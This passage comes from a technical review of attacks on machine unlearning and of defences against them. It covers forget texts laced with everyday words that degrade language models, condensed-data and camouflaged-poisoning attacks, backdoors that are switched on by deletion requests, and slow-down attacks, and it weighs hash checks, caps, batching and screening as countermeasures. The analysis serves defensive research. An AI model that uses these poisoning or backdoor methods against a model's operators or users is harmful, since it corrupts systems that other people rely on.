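A developer without the stored texts can estimate the similarity with MinHash, which Liu and colleagues name as a standard tool for finding approximate duplicates. The developer applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. For a well-chosen function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J. The developer repeats this with, for example, 128 different functions and estimates J as the share of results that match. At four bytes each, the 128 results take 512 bytes per document. Like an image hash that tolerates small changes, this fingerprint helps find a record but can't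 show that a submission is identical to it.

Jaccard similarity also works poorly for excerpts, since a page copied exactly from a long book shares only a small part of the book's sequences. A better measure is the share of the submission's sequences that appear anywhere in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to find texts that OLMo 2 had not trained on. It kept a text only if fewer than 20 per cent of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. It calls an earlier benchmark's 80 per cent cut-off permissive, because texts that overlap heavily with the training data can still be classed as unseen.

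For an operator who wants to accept only training texts, these cut-offs work in reverse, so requiring an overlap of 80 per cent is stricter than requiring 20 per cent. Neither would stop the altered document. If each word were one token, the document would have 988 sequences of length 13, and the ten changes would affect 130 of them, leaving 858, or 87 per cent, intact. The operator can't accept every text with some overlap either, because the texts that Shi and colleagues selected as unseen still shared 5.3 per cent of their sequences with the training data on average.

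Searching a large training set this way is feasible. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of text for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in their test documents. They removed 156 overlapping documents, but note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

### Forget texts with extra everyday words

Small changes to a text submitted for unlearning can do lasting damage to a model. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) altered such texts so that certain common, harmless words appeared more often. After unlearning the altered texts, the models answered ordinary questions containing those words much worse.

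The cause lies in how gradient ascent treats a text. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, it lowers

Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T

which is the log-probability of each token given those before it. The sum includes every token, whether it names the subject to be forgotten or is just an everyday word. Ren and colleagues cite earlier findings that models don't truly erase the forget text but learn to respond to it with ignorance or invented answers. Everyday words in the forget text can become signals for the same behaviour.

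The tests used LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion). Both models were first trained further on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then had to unlearn 5 or 10 per cent of it. The table shows how well they answered other questions that contained the added words. The score is roughly the share of the correct answer that a model reproduces, and all figures are for unlearning 10 per cent.

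| Model and unlearning method | Original forget texts | Altered forget texts | Altered, with the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

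Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added term that preserves performance on the retained data. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent. The third method trains the model to answer that it doesn't know.

On questions without the added words, the scores changed little. With gradient difference on LLaMA, for example, the score was 0.752 after unlearning the altered texts and 0.702 after unlearning the originals. An operator testing the updated model on such questions would have seen nothing wrong.

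Ren and colleagues also tried two existing defences. Discarding the forget texts on which the model had the highest error left the average score on questions with the added words at 0.34 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Mistral. Further training on clean data raised LLaMA's score to 0.54 but also brought back some of the forgotten answers. Neither defence compares the submission with the training data. An exact hash check would have rejected the altered records, and using the stored originals would have kept the added words out of the unlearning data.

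Their own remedy, scope-aware unlearning, is for operators that compute the step from the submitted text. During unlearning, the computer places a prompt from the forget set in front of an ordinary question x and trains the model to give the correct answer y anyway. If L is the usual unlearning objective, the new one is

L + η · (average error on y, given a forget prompt followed by x)

where η sets the weight of the added term. The operator doesn't have to know which words the requester added.

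The remedy restored the LLaMA scores fully but the Mistral scores only partly. It did not always preserve the forgetting, although Ren and colleagues say that it does. With gradient difference on LLaMA, the score on the forgotten questions was 0.199 with the remedy and 0.008 without it, so the model revealed more of what it was supposed to forget. With NPO on Mistral, the remedy lowered the score on questions without the added words from 0.584 to 0.438.

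In these experiments, the attacker supplied the whole forget set, which was up to a tenth of a fairly small collection that the models had recently learned. One person's documents would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. The size of the request also affected the score. With NPO on LLaMA, the score was 0.217 after unlearning 10 per cent of the collection and 0.552 after unlearning 5 per cent, possibly because the smaller request took fewer training steps.

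Losses in usefulness from repeated unlearning requests add up in language models too. The survey *SoK* (2025) calculates that if each request reduces a model's usefulness by 3 per cent, 20 requests could reduce it by up to 45 per cent, a decline that might hide the damage from a single altered request.

### Incomplete, paraphrased and watermarked texts

Other changes to a forget text do much less harm. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied texts with missing words, texts paraphrased by a language model, and paraphrases with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). None of these changes was meant to damage the model.

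One experiment tested the unlearning of hazardous biological knowledge in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model answered 63.9 per cent of test questions on this subject correctly before unlearning and 32.3 per cent after unlearning the original texts. When it unlearned altered versions of the texts instead, it scored 33.8 per cent with 30 per cent of the tokens masked, 31.4 per cent with paraphrases, and 31.3 or 32.2 per cent with two kinds of watermark. Its general knowledge stayed within 0.6 points of the level after unlearning the original texts. Forgetting became noticeably worse only when more than about 30 per cent of the tokens were missing or the watermark was strong enough to spoil the writing.

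Wang and colleagues say this happens because the important words survive paraphrasing. The paraphrased texts kept 94.5 per cent of the words that another language model had selected as most relevant to the hazardous subject, and unlearning only these words worked about as well as unlearning the full texts.

The results of their second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, were less favourable. Unlearning reduced word-for-word recall from 99.8 to almost zero with every version of the text. But a measure of whether outsiders could still detect the books in the training data, for which zero is ideal, went from −57.5 to only −42.1 with the original text and −53.4 with the paraphrase, so the paraphrase achieved about a quarter of the improvement. The paraphrase also did more damage to the model's knowledge of other material, which fell from 66.9 to 50.7, compared with 57.2 for the original text.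 Wang and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning is robust to such changes holds for the text the model produces, but less so for the traces of its training.

These experiments are also the closest published evidence on requests that only describe what to unlearn. An operator asked to unlearn a subject may have a language model write texts about it. Wang and colleagues present paraphrasing as a stand-in for this, but their paraphrasing model had the original text to work from. A model given only a name or title could omit facts or invent them.

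As with pictures, the size of a change to a text is a poor predictor of the harm it does. If 30 per cent of the words are masked at random, each five-word sequence has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, chance of staying intact, which gives a Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.09. A near-duplicate check would reject the masked text, though unlearning with it works almost as well as with the original. The same check could accept a long document with a few added words of the kind Ren and colleagues used.

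The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested general knowledge but didn't look for everyday words that made the model's answers worse. A language model that paraphrases thousands of forget texts may reuse the same stock phrases, and the model being unlearned could accidentally learn to respond to those phrases as if it lacked knowledge. Neither study tested whether this happens.

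### Can membership inference check a text?

A host with no record of the training texts could try membership inference, but this has had limited success on language models, even under favourable conditions.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They could therefore use 128 reference models in each test, far more than a host could afford to train for a large model. When they matched the amount of training data to the model's size and used each text once, as is typical of large training runs, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The AUROC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters trained on about a seventh of the matching amount of data, again used once. Training a model on the same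 texts ten times raised the AUROC to 0.797. Results for single texts were unstable, and many could change with the order of the training data.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.68. Scores improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect the tests to work much better on larger models.

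Banaei and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B after inserting 7,814 documents into its data. Each document came from a pair of similar ones, and a coin toss decided which of the two to insert. The official model, which had trained on the same data without the inserted documents, served as an almost ideal reference. For a document d, the test computes

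(average log-probability per token in the tested model) − (the same average in the reference model)

A high result suggests that the model trained on document d. For previously unseen documents inserted once, the AUROC was 0.767. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the other documents, the test recognised only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. A host that screened requests at this threshold would reject about 96 per cent of genuine documents.

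Adjusting for random variation within each document raised the share to 8.8 per cent, and adding a separate threshold for each type of text raised it further to 31.4 per cent. Both figures depend on the near-ideal reference. The AUROC fell to 0.603 with an earlier published version of the model as the reference, and the best method without any reference reached 0.566.

The test worked much better on scientific papers that the model had been trained on repeatedly. It identified 6 per cent of papers the model had been trained on once, 41 per cent of those it had been trained on four times and 79 per cent of those it had been trained on eight times, though the last two figures are based on only about a hundred pairs each.

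Recognising a text would not show that it was unaltered. Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the LaTeX version of a paper and found about a third of the original effect when they measured it on the PDF version. A copy with ten changed words should preserve much more of the effect. The model also assigned higher probability to papers they never inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. This increase was larger than the additional effect of inserting a paper.

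Tests of whole collections work better because the variation between documents averages out. With the near-ideal reference, 13 pairs of inserted and similar uninserted documents were enough to detect training in 80 per cent of trials. A host could use such a test when a publisher asks it to unlearn an archive, but it would need comparable articles that the model was not trained on. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 uninserted scientific papers with forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Even with well-matched articles, the test would assess only the collection as a whole, so a publisher could include a few altered articles among hundreds of genuine ones without changing the result much.

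## Can a request do harm when its data match exactly?

An exact match check ensures that the operator unlearns the values the developer trained on. But people can still choose which of their genuine records to withdraw, and the check doesn't detect whether someone prepared those records before training in order to withdraw them later.

### Choosing which genuine records to withdraw

Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 how much it matters which pictures are forgotten. For each size of forget set, they drew 3,000 random sets of genuine training pictures and unlearned each by gradient ascent. Unlearning the worst set of ten pictures left the model with a 30.9 per cent error on the retained pictures, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set.

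Ten altered copies did far more damage, lowering accuracy by about 91 points. However, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten pictures from 50,000, so worse sets probably exist. A real requester can choose only among their own records. Someone who contributed 20 pictures has 184,756 possible sets of ten, while someone who contributed ten has one. The requester would also need to know a lot about the model to find the most damaging set.

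Most of the harm seems to come from gradient ascent. Ten pictures are such a small part of the training set that a model retrained without them should be about as accurate as before. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with exact unlearning, using 500 random sets of each size. Small sets were more dangerous with gradient ascent, but with exact unlearning the choice of pictures mattered slightly more for larger sets, because retraining then leaves out more data.

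Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, ask how much damage a requester can do with a fixed number of deletions. They prove, in a simple setting, that two advantages can each increase the damage. An adaptive requester sees how the model changes after each deletion before choosing the next. A collective requester can use knowledge of the whole training set, for example because many contributors share information.

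Suppose records A and B are near-duplicates. Deleting either one alone doesn't lower the model's accuracy, but deleting both lowers it by 10 points. If the records have different owners, the two can coordinate their requests to cause a loss that neither could cause alone.

In their experiments, Cianfarani and Cohen ranked records by Shapley value, the average improvement a record brings across all the orders in which the developer could add the records. In the example, A and B each have a value of 5. If a third record, C, always adds 4 points, its value is 4. With one deletion allowed, the method deletes A or B, which does no damage, although deleting C would lose 4 points. The method therefore doesn't always find the most damaging deletion, but in tests on image classifiers it did clearly more damage than random deletion.

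Such requests need not be malicious. In one of their examples, members of a romance authors' guild vote to withdraw all their books from a language model. The members would be exercising their rights, and a check on the data would find nothing wrong.

### Useful data contributed in order to be withdrawn

Ma and colleagues designed their "unlearning usability attack" to pass a hash table check. The attacker contributes a few synthetic pictures that condense the information in a much larger collection. After training, the attacker asks for exactly those pictures to be unlearned, and their hashes are in the table.

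The attacker condenses a collection by adjusting the synthetic pictures until their average features, as computed by many different neural networks, match those of the real pictures. A model trained on the condensed pictures alone is more accurate than one trained on the same number of ordinary pictures.

Ma and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The attacker may know all the training data through a dishonest developer, know 1 to 10 per cent of it through other contributors, or know nobody else's data. In the last case, the attacker condenses a related public dataset. For example, the attacker might use plain handwritten digits against a model trained on digits with photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M).

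The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the operator unlearned ordinary or condensed pictures. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the parameter changes saved during training.

| Attacker's knowledge | Data | Share withdrawn | Gradient ascent, ordinary | Gradient ascent, condensed | Amnesiac, ordinary | Amnesiac, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all training data | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 89.4 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 10.3 |
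| 2% of training data | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 89.3 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 10.2 |
| nobody else's data | MNIST-M | 0.66% | 98.5 | 51.6 | 83.6 | 46.3 |
| nobody else's data | Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 74.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 47.7 |

According to the abstract, unlearning at most 1 per cent of the data lowers accuracy by up to 50 per cent, but the largest loss in the results is almost 77 points, for amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10. This method subtracts the model changes saved during training. The condensed pictures have such saved changes, unlike altered copies, and subtracting them reduced accuracy to chance level.

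In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 model reached 89.7 per cent accuracy when trained without the condensed pictures and 89.5 per cent when trained with them. Retraining the model after the withdrawal would therefore barely change its accuracy, so the damage must come from the approximate unlearning methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the amount of information the model loses, but they also list the attack as one that works only on approximate unlearning.

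The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 21 to 44 points after unlearning 0.2 per cent of the data. Zhou and colleagues included the attack in their comparison and unlearned 5 per cent, but test accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 0.5 to 3 points. They used a different network and mainly measured whether chosen inputs were misclassified, so they may have adapted the attack to a different goal.

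### Poison that a request activates

Some attackers plant harmful data before training and activate them with an unlearning request. In camouflaged poisoning, which Di and colleagues introduced in 2022, the attacker contributes two groups of records, called the poison and the camouflage. The camouflage counteracts the mistake that the poison would otherwise cause, so the trained model behaves normally until the attacker has the camouflage unlearned.

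The linear model described earlier, in which training adds up the records, shows why a match check doesn't help. If the poison adds v to the model and the camouflage adds −v, they cancel out. Unlearning the camouflage removes −v and leaves v. Retraining without the camouflage would produce the same model, so exact unlearning completes the attack. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, camouflaged poisoning never succeeded before unlearning and succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent of cases afterwards, including 85 per cent with SISA.

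*ReVeil* (2025) uses the same idea to hide a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger pattern. In its scenario, the provider tests the trained model for poisoning before deployment, while the camouflage still suppresses the backdoor. The attacker can prepare both groups of records without access to the provider's model.

An attacker may be able to create a backdoor without planting anything in the training data. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues searched for a subset of the attacker's unaltered records and a matching trigger, so that withdrawing the subset would create the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attacker contributed 10 per cent of the training data and withdrew about a fifth of that, or 2.1 per cent of the training set. With one approximate unlearning method, the trigger then worked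 72 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random subset and trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91 to 87 per cent.

This attacker needs a lot of data, since 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures. The figures also assume that the attacker has full access to the model. When the attacker owned 40 per cent of the data but had only a substitute model trained on the real model's outputs, the success rate ranged from 22 to 65 per cent.

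Liu and colleagues also planted the trigger in 0.5 to 1 per cent of the training pictures. The trigger worked 23 to 37 per cent of the time before unlearning and 45 to 86 per cent afterwards. Two methods for detecting poisoned training data did not stop this version of the attack.

Zhou and colleagues' own attack, from 2025, lets the attacker wait until making the request to choose a target. The attacker plants several groups of examples, each of which shifts the model's parameters in a known direction when withdrawn, and combines withdrawals to steer the model. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 88 to 92 per cent of the time and lowered test accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The attacker must know the network, the training process and the parameters at some point after training.

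### Requests that force retraining

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attack designed to increase the computation needed for unlearning. It targets certified removal, a method for linear models that allows quick updates until their accumulated error becomes too large.

During training, the developer adds random noise that can hide small errors. After each update, the operator raises an upper bound β on the error:

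β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

Here X is the remaining data, Δθ is the change to the parameters and γ is a constant that depends on the error function. If β exceeds a fixed limit, the operator has to retrain.

The attacker slightly alters their records before contributing them, so that removing them later requires a large Δθ. Because Δθ appears twice in the formula, a change ten times as large uses up the limit a hundred times as fast. Marchant and colleagues cite earlier results in which an update was about 1,000 times as fast as retraining and the operator could make up to 10,000 updates before retraining. With those figures, a request takes as long as 1.1 updates on average, including its share of the retraining time. If the operator has to retrain after every 100 requests, the average rises to 11.

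A hash comparison does not defeat this attack, because the altered records are part of the training set and the attacker withdraws them unchanged, so their hashes match. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) also describes the attack as placing poisoned data in the training set. Ma and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that a hash comparison defeats it.

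The evidence is less clear for Zhao and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*. Its abstract describes malicious requests that arrive all at once or one after another, but doesn't specify when the attacker alters the data. Zhou and colleagues group its attacks with those that plant data before training. If this grouping is right, a hash check would accept the requests.

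The table compares these attacks with altered copies.

| Attack | When the attacker alters data | Exact match check | Effect of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | at the request | rejects it | avoids the harm |
| Selection of genuine records | never | accepts it | avoids most harm from small sets |
| Condensed data | before training | accepts it | avoids the harm |
| Camouflaged poisoning | before training | accepts it | completes the attack |
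| Slow-down attack | before training | accepts it | is the cost the attacker wants to cause |

### Limits on the size of requests

An operator could cap how many records each person can withdraw at once. The cap would have to be very low, since the selection attack worked with ten genuine pictures and Ma and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 worked with 100. Marchant and colleagues point out that an attacker can create fake accounts, so a cap per person works only if the operator checks identities.

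A strict cap on the number of records conflicts with the right to erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR sets no such maximum. Article 12(5) lets an organisation refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the organisation must demonstrate that they are. Someone who asks once for the removal of all their own photographs would hardly fit that description. Spreading the removals out doesn't solve the problem, because at ten photographs a month, a person with 400 would wait more than three years, far longer than the GDPR's time limits allow.

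### Processing requests in batches

If the operator collects requests and retrains on a fixed schedule, as CNIL allows, the slow-down attack becomes mostly pointless, because the operator would retrain anyway. Retraining also avoids the damage from condensed data, but camouflaged poisoning would still work.

Batching is less useful with approximate methods. Liu and colleagues mixed their attacker's records with randomly chosen records from other people. When the other people's records made up 60 per cent of the batch, the backdoor worked about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent without them. The unlearning method in this test adds up the gradients, so other people's records don't reduce the weight of the attacker's. A method that averages the gradients might dilute the attack more.

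Batching requests also prevents attackers from adjusting each request to the last update, but honest people can't adjust their requests either. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a company that processes all requests together and then publishes the model's parameters. Bob tests the model beforehand, finds no trace of his personal information and makes no request. After the company unlearns other people's data, the published model reveals his information, and he can no longer have it removed.

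Processing requests one at a time can damage a model even without an attacker. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that as one approximate method handled successive requests, accuracy fell on both retained and test pictures and unlearning became less effective. Each step trained the model on only 2 per cent of the samples and altered versions of them, which gradually weakened it.

### Screening contributions before training

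A developer can reject suspicious data before training without limiting anyone's right to erasure, but recognising such data is difficult. Ma and colleagues ran four detectors of poisoned data on CIFAR-10. The detectors caught 57.5 to 100 per cent of ordinary backdoor samples but none of the condensed pictures, which improve a model during training.

Tests of the model may do better. Zhou and colleagues used three methods to look for signs of a backdoor in a model's classes. Six of the nine earlier attacks, including those by Ma and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, were flagged by at least one method, but none of the methods flagged Zhou and colleagues' own attack.

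The developer can also limit how much data each person contributes. This would make Liu and colleagues' attack much harder, because the attacker must own at least a tenth of the training data.

An operator could also remove all of a contributor's records whenever they withdraw any. The attacker could then no longer pick a harmful subset, and withdrawing the camouflage would remove the poison too. The right to erasure doesn't oblige an operator to keep training on the rest of someone's data. However, honest contributors may want to withdraw one photograph and leave the others, and an attacker could put the poison and the camouflage in separate accounts. The rule also wouldn't stop Ma and colleagues' attacker, who already withdraws everything. There seem to be no published tests of the rule.

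### Repairing the model afterwards

The operator may have to carry out a valid request even if it harms the model. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) therefore proposes "healing", which means reducing the unwanted effects of unlearning that the operator must perform. It notes that even perfect unlearning can change a model in ways its owner doesn't want, and reports significant damage in simple cases without an elaborate attack.

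Healing a model is compatible with the right to erasure only if the withdrawn data stay forgotten. In Ren and colleagues' tests on language models, further training on clean data brought back some of the forgotten answers, so an operator would have to verify the erasure again after healing.
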